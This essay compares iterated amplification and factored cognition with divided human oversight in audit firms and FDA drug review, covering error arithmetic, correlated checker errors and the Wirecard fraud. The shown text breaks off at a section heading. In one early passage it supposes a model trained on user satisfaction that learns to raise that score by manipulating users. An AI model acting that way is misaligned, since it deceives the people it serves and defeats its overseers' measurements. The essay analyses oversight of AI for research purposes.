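# How organizations divide up oversight, and what that shows about iterated amplification

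## What iterated amplification assumes about dividing a problem

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training an AI system on tasks whose results no single person can judge. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines them into one answer. A new model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats with the better model. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described the method and tried it on small algorithmic puzzles.

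Organizations divided judgements among people long before anyone proposed doing so with machines. An audit firm splits a company's accounts among teams, and a drug regulator gives the chemistry and the clinical trials of one application to different reviewers. These are examples of divided oversight, in which several checkers each examine a part and somebody combines their findings into one verdict on the overseen party, whether a company, an applicant or an AI system. The central assumption Christiano and colleagues make is that a person coordinating several copies of a model can do better than one copy alone. They cite the success of human organizations as support, though others dispute whether a bureaucracy is a fair model of what they propose.

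### A training signal for work nobody can grade

Training a model requires a way to score its output. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can score the labels a model gives to photographs. Christiano and colleagues addressed harder tasks, "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy, securing a large computer network or designing a city's transit system. One person cannot take in enough of such a task to tell good work from bad. The results would eventually show the difference, but a training run cannot wait ten years to see how well a transit system works. Scoring something easier to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, risks producing a model that raises the measure by manipulating the users.

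Amplification replaces the missing score with an answer from a team made up of a person, H, and several copies of the current model, X. H asks X a few subquestions, one at a time, that would help with the main question, then uses the replies to write a final answer. Suppose X cannot say whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, but does know how much of each dissolves in a litre. H asks for both amounts, gets 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and answers "sugar". The team can do slightly more than X can do alone.

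In the next step, distillation, X trains on pairs of questions and team answers until it can predict the team's answer on its own. The improved X then serves as H's assistant, so the team improves too, and X is always learning from something a little better than itself. In the 2018 implementation, these steps ran at the same time. Another model learned to imitate H's subquestions and final answers, so it could replace H and produce training pairs in bulk.

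One of the five puzzles shows how the ability grows. The task is to find where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle of 64 items is repeated up to 63 times. Looking up the result of a single shuffle is trivial. To find the position after 2k shuffles, H asks where the item is after k, then asks the same question about that new position. At the start X answers at random, so the team manages only the two or three shuffles it can follow without help. Once X has learned those, the team can reach 7, and after that 15, 31 and 63. Each round needs only one layer of delegation, not the whole tree of questions, because distillation has already trained X to answer the questions in the lower layers. If all goes well, the result approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H.

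The distilled model need not divide the work the way the team did, and it may treat the problem as a single piece. Its answer also comes without the kind of record an audit firm keeps of who looked at what.

On all five puzzles, the amplified model learned almost as fast as a model that learned from correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting procedure, while ordinary training took tens of millions of solved examples. But in these experiments H was a program the researchers wrote for each puzzle, not a person, and they say the results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language account of the same work, says that a person who receives a piece of the task must be able to identify the smaller pieces that make it up, and that a person must be able to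 do the smallest pieces. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that empirical validation of this family of oversight schemes is still limited.

### Factored cognition and the tree behind the training

Without the training, iterated amplification is a tree of people asking each other questions. HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH", is the ideal version of that tree. In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of a machine, which answers exactly as the same person would with the help of the same machine, so the consultations never end. No one can build HCH, but repeated amplification and distillation would approach it if every step went perfectly. If copies of one person would fail at a problem even with endless consultation, a model that imitates them has no obvious way to succeed.

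Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people working in such a tree can do complex intellectual work by splitting it into small tasks, each solvable without knowledge of the wider context. Doing without that context is the hard part. An engineer who designs the steering of a car knows that it is a car and can talk to the colleague who designs the brakes. A worker in the tree has only a question, perhaps fifteen minutes, and the answers that come back from below. If the question concerns a hundred-page design document, each worker reads only fragments of it, and the hope is that workers can keep dividing the question until each part depends only on isolated facts.

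Some tasks look close to hopeless under this rule. One example is asking people who have never learned calculus to write a good textbook on general relativity, with each person working for only one day. None of them could learn the theory in a day, so the understanding would have to lie in how their notes and questions were arranged, and the individual sentences would still have to be correct. Nobody knows whether any arrangement achieves this. After exploratory trials with people in 2018, the research nonprofit Ought said only that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

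Amplification assumes that the tree can reach good answers and that those answers stay trustworthy as the tree grows. Evidence for one assumption may not support the other. Each round needs only a modest gain in ability. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the next model has something to learn from, and the copies can work one after another if the task doesn't allow them to work in parallel. But errors can compound across rounds. Suppose each copy of X gives a badly wrong answer 1% of the time, and H relies on ten of them. The team then goes wrong about 10% of the time. If the distilled model keeps that error rate, a team of ten copies of it in the second round can attempt much harder questions but goes wrong about 63% of the time.

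The losses were far smaller in the 2018 puzzles, where accuracy fell only slightly with each extra layer. This may be partly because some of the hand-written splits contained their own checks. The split for finding the shortest path through a network tests whether a suggested next stop is adjacent to the current one, and returns a question mark if it is not. Mistakes in assessing a transit plan are seldom so easy to detect.

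### When a part can be judged alone

The standard account of why division works at all comes from Herbert Simon, a theorist of organizations. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, tells of two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each and whose telephones keep ringing. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and makes the watch from ten of the larger ones, so that a phone call costs only a few parts' worth of work. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part, Tempus gets through all 1,000 without a break about 44 times in a million attempts, while Hora finishes a subassembly nine times out of ten. By Simon's rough estimate Tempus needs 4,000 times as long per watch. (An exact calculation gives nearer 2,000, which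 does Tempus little good.)

Hora's method works only if his subassemblies hold together when he puts them down. Simon argues that the counterpart in problem solving is a partial result that someone can recognize as progress. He gives the example of a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. Blind search would take fifty billion billion tries on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to five hundred. The click shows that one dial is right without any knowledge of the other nine. Without it, dividing the dials among ten people would gain nothing, because none of them could tell whether their own dial was right. Divided oversight similarly needs some way to check each part without knowing the others.

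Simon called systems that allow this sort of local judgement "nearly decomposable". Their parts interact strongly inside themselves and only weakly with each other. He used the example of a well-insulated building with good walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room evens out within hours, while the building as a whole takes days. Once the rooms have evened out, one thermometer in each is enough to measure nearly all the variation in the building. In the short run each part behaves nearly independently, and in the long run it depends on the others only in aggregate. Simon thought that the departments of an organization work much like the rooms, because people deal mostly with colleagues in their own department.

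A checker can judge one part of a nearly decomposable system with little more than a summary of the rest, because the parts interact only weakly. That summary belongs to the interface, the agreed boundary between two parts, which includes what the checker of one part learns about the other. If the split instead cuts through a tightly connected part, strong interactions cross the boundary and a summary is no longer enough.

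Nearly decomposable systems are a vanishingly small share of all the systems one could write down, although Simon believed they were common in nature and society. He also observed that an outline has room for the relations among major parts and the relations inside each part, but "no place" for the relations between a detail of one part and a detail of another. People who think in outlines tend to lose that information. He left it partly open whether we understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it only looks hierarchic because we miss whatever is not. The same doubt applies when a team of checkers working from an outline reports that the parts hardly interact, because the outline may have left the interactions out.

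### The arithmetic of divided and repeated checks

Suppose a system is divided well into 100 parts, and each part has one checker that judges correctly 99% of the time. If the checkers' errors are independent, the chance that all 100 judgements are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) start from the same observation about language models, that a model that errs on 1% of its steps should fail after only about 100 steps of a long task.

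The usual remedy is to have a second checker judge every part. If the two checkers' misses are fully independent, both miss a given part with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If the right judgement also prevails whenever at least one of them has it, the chance of getting all 100 parts right rises to about 99%.

Meyerson and colleagues took repetition much further. Their system made more than a million moves without an error to solve a Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. It made separate calls to a model for each move and kept sampling answers until one led every other by a set number of votes, k. If there is a single rival answer and the model gives the right one with probability p, greater than one half, the right answer wins with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). For a model that is right 99% of the time, a lead of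 three votes gives about a one-in-three chance of a faultless million moves, and a lead of four gives about 99%, so a little more sampling can make the system much more reliable.

Voting takes little compute only if the model's mistakes are spread across different wrong answers. If the model favours one wrong answer at some step, more votes make that answer more certain to win. The researchers treat such correlated errors as a separate danger, and their system discards replies with warning signs, such as broken formatting, instead of counting them. They also took the division into steps as given, which is reasonable for a puzzle whose moves are already separate. The result is good evidence for the arithmetic of repeated checks, but no evidence that anyone can find a comparable way to divide a messy problem.

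Now suppose the two checkers share a blind spot that accounts for half of each one's 1% miss rate. They both miss the same 0.5% of parts, and their other misses almost never coincide. The chance of getting all 100 parts right drops from 99% to about 60%. Adding more checkers with the same blind spot barely helps, and can't raise the chance above 61%.

Real checkers share errors to roughly this degree. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of three-person committees with those of two AI models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, on 3,957 safety-related questions. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, the two models' errors correlated at 0.60, and those of a committee and a model at 0.41. The half-shared blind spot above corresponds to about 0.5. If the measured correlations also held among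 checkers who miss only 1% of the time, a pair of models would get all 100 parts right about 55% of the time, and a committee with a model about 66%. They may well not hold, since the committees and both models were wrong on more than a third of the questions. Mixing kinds of checker seems to help, though much less than full independence would.

The same study bears on the assumption that it is enough for one of two judgements to be right. An arbiter that always chose correctly between the committee and Sonnet would have been right on 78.0% of the questions, against 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The study tested real rules for choosing in 260 configurations, and even the best rule for each did 0.3 percentage points worse, on average, than always trusting the better source. Recombination, the step that turns judgements on the parts into one judgement on the whole, can therefore lose correct judgements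 that the checkers have already made. The problem is milder where checkers look for flaws and any single alarm triggers a closer look, but then somebody has to investigate the false alarms.

Another of their results raises a concern for amplification in particular. In one condition, Gemini broke each question into subtasks and suggested answers to most of them for people to review. The committees' overall accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on the questions Gemini got wrong when working alone, the committees were right only 21.8% of the time, compared with 36.2% without its help. Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational, so the help may not have caused the drop. If it did, H faces the same risk, because H works from X's answers at every step.

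This arithmetic doesn't account for flaws in how the parts fit together. Suppose one checker judges a transit plan useful, assuming trains every five minutes, while another approves the cost of trains every ten. Even if both checkers are 100% accurate, their combined verdict would approve a railway whose cost nobody has worked out, because the mismatch isn't within either checker's part.

OpenAI partly answers this with the example of a person who must defend a computer network. The person considers attacks on the servers and attacks on the routers separately, then adds a subtask on how the two might interact. Two parts form only one pair, but 100 parts form 4,950, not counting flaws that involve three parts at once. Someone has to choose which pairs to check. If the problem is nearly decomposable, only a few will need checking, but choosing them well may require much of the understanding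 of the whole that dividing the problem was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Five questions for each case

How much a real case of divided oversight reveals about amplification depends on the answers to five questions.

- Who chose the split? An overseen party that draws the boundaries between the parts also decides, knowingly or not, what falls between them.
- What did each checker see? Factored cognition requires self-contained subtasks. Reviewers who know the whole project and talk over lunch may do excellent work, but their success is weaker evidence for a tree of isolated workers.
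- How did the organization recombine the parts? A vote, a chain of summaries and a single accountable judge each lose different information.
- How did misses come to light? Without an accident, a whistleblower or an independent second look, an arrangement that misses a great deal can have the same clean record as one that misses nothing.
- How able was the overseen party compared with its checkers? A company usually knows its own business better than its auditors do, but both consist of people with roughly the same powers of reasoning. Amplification is for an AI system that can out-think any person who checks it.

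## The audit of a large company's accounts

Listed companies publish accounts every year, and an outside audit firm gives an opinion on whether those accounts are fairly stated. The opinion is short and covers the whole company. For a multinational, hundreds of people in dozens of countries may contribute to it, most of whom see only a small part of the business. Audit firms have divided this judgement among their staff for generations, and regulators now inspect a sample of the audits, so the record is longer and better measured than for most kinds of divided oversight.

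### Splitting one opinion into small tests

Auditors first divide the accounts by line, such as cash, inventory, revenue and debt. They then divide each line into assertions, the separate claims a company makes by publishing a figure. A company that reports $200 million of inventory is claiming that the goods exist, that it owns them, that it has left nothing out and that they are worth $200 million. Each claim needs its own test. To check that the goods exist, an auditor picks entries from the stock records and looks for the goods in the warehouse. To check that the records are complete, the auditor picks goods in the warehouse and looks for them in the records.

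A trainee can do either test well while knowing little about the rest of the company. The value of the goods is harder to judge in isolation. Whether a warehouse of phones is worth what it cost depends on how fast the phones are selling and when the company will launch the next model. The evidence on both may be in someone else's files.

Auditors can't look at every item, so they test samples. The size of a sample depends on how large an error must be to be material, meaning that it would change the decisions of people who use the accounts. Suppose a company has recorded $100 million owed by customers, and the auditor wants to catch an overstatement of $3.75 million, which would make 3.75% of the recorded dollars false. If the auditor picks n dollars at random and traces each one to an invoice, the chance that all of them look genuine is (1 − 0.0375)ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 79. So 79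 checks give a 95% chance of catching the error, whether the company has a thousand customers or a million. The calculation assumes that the auditor will recognize any false dollar in the sample.

Junior staff carry out most of the tests and write up what they did. Managers review these write-ups. The engagement partner, who leads the audit, settles the difficult judgements and takes responsibility for the opinion. At each higher level, people read less of the original evidence and more of their colleagues' descriptions of it.

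In the United States, a firm can't release its opinion until a second senior person agrees. *AS 1220*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), sets the rules for this review. The PCAOB writes the auditing standards for US-listed companies and inspects the firms that audit them. The reviewer must know enough to have led the audit, but can't have led it in either of the two previous years. By talking to the team and reading its documentation, the reviewer evaluates the team's most significant judgements, such as where it saw a risk of fraud and why it let an error stand, and looks for serious risks the team missed. The reviewer may approve the opinion only if this work reveals no significant failing.

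The second judgement therefore depends heavily on evidence the first team collected. If a trainee accepted a forged invoice and filed it neatly, the manager, the partner and the quality reviewer may all see a file in good order. Their errors would be correlated because they all read the same document. *Engagement Quality Review*, a later study by PCAOB staff of how the review had worked in practice, reported some evidence that audits improved after the standard took effect, but nothing that showed the standard was the cause. The review added very few hours compared with the length of an audit and probably does some good, though nobody has measured how much.

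### Subsidiaries and errors that add up

Local auditors often know a foreign subsidiary's language, laws and business customs far better than the headquarters team does. *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets the rules for using local auditors. The board's standards apply in many countries outside the United States. A group auditor plans the whole audit and forms the opinion. Component auditors work on the parts, which may be subsidiaries, branches or functions such as a shared payments office.

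The group auditor chooses the components. The IAASB's staff explain in *Basis for Conclusions* (2022) that the board wanted auditors to be free to divide a group by location or activity even where its managers divide it differently. This gives the company less power over the split, but it still has some because it designs the legal structure and information systems that the auditors have to work with. The standard lists an overly complex structure as a possible sign of fraud.

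Unlike the isolated workers in factored cognition, component auditors exchange information with the group auditor. The group auditor has to tell them about relevant risks, people and companies with close ties to the group, and any doubts about the group's survival. They report back the errors they found, signs of bias in managers' judgements, weak controls, suspected fraud and an overall conclusion. The group auditor then discusses anything significant with them and decides whether to read more of their files. The IAASB strengthened this two-way communication when it revised the standard partly in response to inspectors' findings.

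Somebody also has to check how the parts fit together. If one subsidiary sells $50 million of components to another, both may keep perfect books, yet adding their revenues would overstate the group's by $50 million, because the sale was within the group. Under the IAASB standard, the group auditor takes responsibility for testing the consolidation, the process that combines the subsidiaries' figures and cancels such sales, and for checking that no subsidiary is missing. Nobody had the job of checking how the parts fit together for the railway whose usefulness and cost were approved on different timetables. The group's engagement partner remains accountable for the whole opinion, and the published report normally doesn't mention the component auditors.

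A different problem arises when small errors add up across the parts. Suppose that errors totalling $5 million would be material to a group with ten subsidiaries. To leave a margin, the auditors plan their work around a lower figure of $3.75 million, which they call performance materiality. If a separate team tests each subsidiary to that same threshold, each may correctly report that it found nothing larger while an error just below the threshold remains. Together the ten errors could come to almost $37.5 million, more than seven times the amount that would mislead investors, even though no team misjudged its own part.

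The IAASB defines aggregation risk as the probability that undetected and uncorrected errors add up to more than the materiality threshold for the accounts as a whole. This risk generally grows with the number of components that auditors test separately, so the group auditor must set a lower threshold for each component than for the group.

Auditors must judge how much lower to set each subsidiary's threshold. Dividing $3.75 million by ten gives $375,000 per subsidiary, and errors just under those thresholds can't add up to more than the group's figure. But if each subsidiary has $100 million of customer debts, the sample needed in each one rises from 79 to about 800. The standard allows smaller samples, because the subsidiaries' thresholds may add up to more than the group's. All ten subsidiaries are unlikely to be wrong by the maximum amount in the same direction. If their errors are independent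 and as likely to be too high as too low, the total tends to grow with the square root of the number of subsidiaries. On that assumption, each could have a threshold of about $1.2 million ($3.75 million divided by √10) and a sample of about 250.

This saving disappears if the errors have a common cause. When head office presses every subsidiary to meet a profit target, the errors will tend to run in the same direction, and nearly $12 million of overstatement could get past ten teams that each found nothing wrong. No formula in the standard settles this, so the group auditor has to consider how finely the accounts are divided, what risks are peculiar to each component and what errors earlier audits found. Sometimes the auditor can avoid the problem by testing a large balance across the whole group at once instead of dividing it.

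### Wirecard's missing cash

Wirecard was a German payments company that joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, in 2018. It said that partner firms processed payments on its behalf in countries where it had no licence. Most of its reported profit came from this business, and the proceeds supposedly sat in escrow accounts that a trustee held in Asia. EY, one of the Big Four audit firms, had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. The escrow accounts were supposed to hold about €1.9 billion by the end of 2019, but the money did not exist.

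Cash is usually one of the easiest things to audit, because the auditor can ask the bank how much is there. The bank's answer is like the click of a dial on Simon's defective safe. But according to the *Financial Times*, when EY audited Wirecard's accounts for 2016 to 2018, it did not check directly with the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money. It relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. The evidence came from people who would have had to be involved in the fraud, so the test could not expose them.

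The escrow cash also connected parts of the audit that an outline would have treated separately. If the money was real, somebody had paid it, which was good evidence that the partners' customers and Wirecard's sales were real too. Without the cash, most of the profit of recent years was unsupported. Careful work on the rest of the accounts could not make up for that, and a second reviewer who read the same screenshots was unlikely to notice anything wrong.

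The people who exposed the fraud were outside this structure. Journalists at the *Financial Times*, led by Dan McCrum, had questioned Wirecard's accounts since 2015, and so had several short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. Pav Gill, a former company lawyer in Singapore, gave the newspaper documents that pointed to forged contracts there, and it published the story in early 2019. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, responded by banning short sales of Wirecard shares for two months and filing a criminal complaint against two of the journalists.

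After another report that October about apparently invented business with the partners, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG for a special audit. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify the partner revenues for 2016 to 2018, or about €1 billion of escrow balances. Wirecard and its partners had not produced enough evidence for KPMG to determine whether the revenues existed.

By then the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. In June 2020 both banks disowned the documents EY had received, and EY declined to approve the 2019 accounts. Wirecard admitted within days that the €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its total assets, probably did not exist, and then filed for insolvency. EY said that parties in several countries had carried out an elaborate fraud to deceive it. That seems to be true, but German regulators found that the firm had breached its professional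 duties. In 2023 they fined it €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed companies for two years.

EY repeated the same weak test in each audit, so its successive approvals were not independent checks. KPMG did better partly because it would not count missing evidence as a pass. But KPMG was brought in only because a newspaper had kept publishing stories about the company.

### Who usually finds fraud

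Other large frauds have come to light in similar ways. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied reported frauds at large US companies from 1996 to 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed about 17% of the frauds that the company's own management or board did not reveal, and journalists and industry regulators exposed about 13% each. Auditors exposed about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US securities regulator, about 7%.

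The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members about frauds they have investigated, most of them thefts from an employer and far smaller than Wirecard's. In the 2024 edition of its *Report to the Nations*, tips had exposed 43% of 1,921 cases, and external audits had exposed 3%. About half of the tips came from employees. Company directors also seem to see tips as important. In 2025, PCAOB staff interviewed more than 250 chairs of audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's auditor. Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* says their discussions of fraud focused on whistleblower hotlines as a key means of detection.

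These figures are somewhat unfair to auditors. An external audit isn't designed to find every employee who pads an expense claim, and nobody can count the frauds that people never attempted because they expected an audit. The figures also cover only frauds that somebody found. Dyck, Morse and Zingales later tried to estimate the rest in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), using the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. Its clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to look hard for problems their predecessor had left behind. The researchers used how much more fraud came to light at those companies to estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times.

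Auditors find a minority of the frauds that come to light, and most frauds may never come to light. Employees often know things that no test of a sample would reveal, because they were there when it happened or because somebody asked them to sign a false document. They can also report what they know without waiting for an auditor to ask the right question. HCH has no counterpart to this, since everyone in the tree answers only the question they are given.

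### What inspectors count

The PCAOB measures auditors differently, by reviewing their work. In 2025 its inspectors examined sections of 780 audits at 143 firms (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). Part I.A of a firm's inspection report lists the most serious deficiencies, where the firm issued its opinion without gathering enough appropriate evidence to support it. The deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits with at least one Part I.A deficiency.

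Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the rates for the six largest US firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

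The accounts can be right even when the audit has a deficiency. An auditor may fail to test how a company estimated its bad debts, for example, and the estimate may still be sound. Inspectors found deficiencies in 39 of the 312 audits they inspected at these six firms in 2025. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents the audit profession, points out in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that only one of the 312 led to a restatement, a formal correction of the published accounts.

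That is somewhat reassuring, but less than it appears, because a company restates its accounts only if somebody discovers the error, and an auditor who gathered too little evidence is less likely to find it. A clean inspection doesn't show that the accounts were right either, since inspectors review selected sections of an audit and don't audit the company again.

Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky and only some at random, so the deficiency rate isn't an estimate for all of a firm's audits either. The typical audit may well be better than the inspected ones, and a change in how inspectors choose could move the rate even if the auditors' work stayed the same. The rate measures how often inspectors thought the evidence was insufficient in the audits they chose, not how often auditors miss a serious misstatement.

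### Better audits or a laxer inspector

The firms say their work improved. EY called its 2025 result its best ever and credited a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. The PCAOB's previous leadership had claimed some credit for the 2024 drop, saying the PCAOB had pressed firms to lower the high rates that followed the pandemic.

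George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubted that better audits could explain the 2025 results. He argued in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, September 2026) that the inspector may have grown lax. He calculated that extending the earlier trend would have put the Big Four at 14% to 17% in 2025, but they came in at 8%. He put the odds that chance explains the fall from 2024 at 1 in 14,000. His arithmetic seems about right, but it only rules out luck. As Kramer recognizes, it can't show whether the audits got better, the inspectors got gentler, or the inspectors chose different audits to inspect.

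Kramer's other evidence is about the institution. The SEC oversees the PCAOB, and under the second Trump administration it had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. The 2024 inspection reports on the Big Four all had the same date, but the 2025 reports on Deloitte and KPMG were dated May 2026, PwC's June and EY's late July. Firms can ask the board to change a draft report, and can ask the SEC to review a final one before publication. Kramer suspects that at least one firm did so successfully, most likely with the board. EY had the steepest fall and the latest report, and three officials who might have had a say in such a request had worked there, including the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent forty years at the firm (SEC, 2026). Kramer concedes that his account piles one speculation on another, and he has no evidence that anyone removed a finding.

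Some of the record counts against him. The fall began to show before the new board arrived. *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (Ho, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the acting chair, George Botic, said preliminary results for the six largest firms were coming down again, though it was too early to know by how much. The SEC appointed Logothetis in January 2026. Rates have also been low before. In 2020 the Big Four's combined rate was 12% and Deloitte's was 4%. The combined rate then rose to 26% in 2022.

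The PCAOB published figures for smaller firms a month after Kramer's article, and they don't suggest that it favoured the Big Four. Jha reports that the rate among smaller US firms with annual inspections fell from 52% to 18%, a proportional drop similar to the Big Four's. More lenient inspections in general could have produced the same pattern, but the rate for foreign firms in the global networks rose slightly, from 24% to 26%, so any leniency would have had to exclude them.

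Neither worldwide nor Canadian inspection results show anything like the sharp American drop in findings in 2025. Worldwide, the share of inspected audits with at least one finding rose from 26% in 2022 to 35% in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*, which summarizes a survey of audit regulators. Canada's audit regulator, CPAB (2026), reported that the share with significant findings fell from 34% in 2023 to 24% in 2024 and 23% in 2025. Regulators define findings differently, so the levels aren't comparable, but the trends differ enough that the cause of the American drop was probably particular to the United States. That is consistent with both heavy investment by the US firms and a change at the US regulator.

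Enforcement against auditors weakened in 2025. The PCAOB and SEC together began 39 actions that year, down from 58 in 2024, according to The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025* (2026). The PCAOB brought 84% of its 2025 actions before its chair resigned in July. Penalizing auditors is separate from inspecting them, so the drop is stronger evidence of a change in the regulatory climate than of a change in what inspectors wrote down.

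Some of the improvement is probably real, since it began under a board that nobody accused of leniency. No one knows how much of the fall from 20% to 8% reflects better audits. When the PCAOB published its fuller results in October 2026, Logothetis said that the staff were still working to identify the causes.

### Who checks the last checker

Managers check juniors, the partner checks managers, the quality reviewer checks the partner, the PCAOB checks the firm, the SEC oversees the PCAOB, and Congress oversees the SEC. Adding levels doesn't remove doubt about the highest one. The people at the top are also the furthest from the invoices, and most of what they know about an audit comes from the levels below.

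Secrecy makes the problem worse. US law keeps draft inspection reports, firms' objections to them and any SEC review confidential, so a reader of the final report can't tell whether a finding was removed or never made. Kramer suggests that a company's audit committee could ask its auditor for the draft report, which the auditor is free to share, or that Congress could demand the records.

A separate team could test this more directly by inspecting a random sample of the same audits without seeing the first team's findings. If the second team, using the standards of 2023, found deficiencies in about 8% of the Big Four's audits, the improvement would be hard to dispute. If it found 20%, the first inspectors had become too lenient or somebody had removed their findings. This test would cost far less than adding a permanent level of oversight, and it would not require anyone to trust the people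 at the top.

The PCAOB's new board plans to judge a firm's overall system of quality control instead of deficiencies in particular audits, as Accounting Today reports. Logothetis has also said that inspectors should use firms' internal assessments to identify the risky clients and accounts that deserve more scrutiny, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). He thinks this could let them inspect more audits, and firms know their own clients best. But it would also give firms a say in what inspectors examine. And if inspectors stop counting deficient audits, nobody will be able to compare later deficiency rates with the 8% recorded for 2025.

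## Drug review at the US Food and Drug Administration

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The evidence includes factory records, animal tests and trials with thousands of patients, and no single official has the training to judge all of it. The FDA gives each part of an application to reviewers from a different discipline, whereas audit firms mostly divide their work among people with the same training. Senior FDA officials then use the reviewers' reports to make one decision.

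### Splitting an application by discipline

Aducanumab (sold as Aduhelm), Biogen's antibody for Alzheimer's disease, is a well-documented example. In the memo explaining its approval, the FDA (2021) recorded what each discipline found. Manufacturing reviewers judged whether the factories could consistently make a pure, sterile drug. Toxicologists reviewed tests in monkeys and mice, and noted that in one mouse study higher doses caused inflammation and bleeding in the brain vessels. Clinical pharmacologists examined how the dose related to the drug's effects in the body. Clinical reviewers judged whether patients benefited and at what risk, and statisticians judged how strong the trial evidence was. Inspectors visited Biogen and two of the clinics that ran its trials.

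Some of these parts are nearly separate. A factory's ability to make a sterile antibody has little to do with whether the antibody slows memory loss, so a manufacturing reviewer can work from a brief summary of the rest. But the clinical reviewer and the statistician examine the same trials and need each other's conclusions.

A cross-discipline team leader combines the reports. A division director and often an office director then weigh the drug's benefits against its risks, and one of them signs the decision. An FDA policy called Equal Voice lets every discipline present its views, but the signing official need not give those views equal weight. If a discipline believes that a pending decision misinterprets the data or breaks the law, it should escalate the dispute through the management chain, if necessary to the head of the FDA's drug center.

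Reviewers also meet during a review and can read other disciplines' work, so if they fail to share what they know, it is hard to blame the rules.

### Disagreements and later safety problems

The FDA must publish its reviews within about a month of approving a new drug, so outsiders can see some of its internal disagreements. For *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration Regarding Approval of Novel Therapeutic Agents* (2020), MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues read the files on all 174 novel drugs approved from 2011 to 2015. They found at least one disagreement in 42 files (24%). Most were about details such as safety warnings or the studies a company would have to do after approval, but 12 files (7%) included a disagreement about whether to approve the drug at all.

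Of the 155 disputes that MacGregor and colleagues counted, 137 were between disciplines or involved the agency's leaders. Medical reviewers accounted for 27 and division directors for 33, but chemistry reviewers for only 4 and microbiologists for none. This fits the idea that manufacturing is easier to judge separately than clinical benefit, although chemists may also have less to disagree about.

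The study can't show how often the dissenters were right. It covers only approved drugs and only the disagreements that somebody wrote down. Office directors never appear in it as opponents of approval, because a drug that the signing official rejected would not be in the sample. The FDA responded to doubt in 11 of the 12 disputed approvals by requiring further studies or a plan to manage the drug's risks.

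Safety problems that emerge after approval also show what the reviews miss. In a 2017 study in *JAMA*, Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 novel drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of nearly 12 years. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and FDA safety announcements. At least one of these events affected 71 drugs (32%). Companies withdrew three drugs, and the FDA added 61 boxed warnings and issued 59 announcements. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a systematic review, cites an older finding that only half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction.

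A drug may need a new warning even if no reviewer made a mistake. Suppose that a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000 and that 3,000 people take it in trials. The chance that none of them suffers liver failure is 0.9999^3,000, or about 74%. Even perfect reviewers would probably not see the danger until many more people took the drug. Counting safety events also misses cases where the FDA wrongly rejects a drug that would have helped people, because patient reports don't reveal those mistakes.

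According to *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that after a 1992 law led to review deadlines, approvals bunched up just before the deadlines, and the drugs approved then had more safety problems later. Hurried reviewers may have missed things, or the applications that took until the deadline may have been the more difficult ones.

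### Two identical trials with different results

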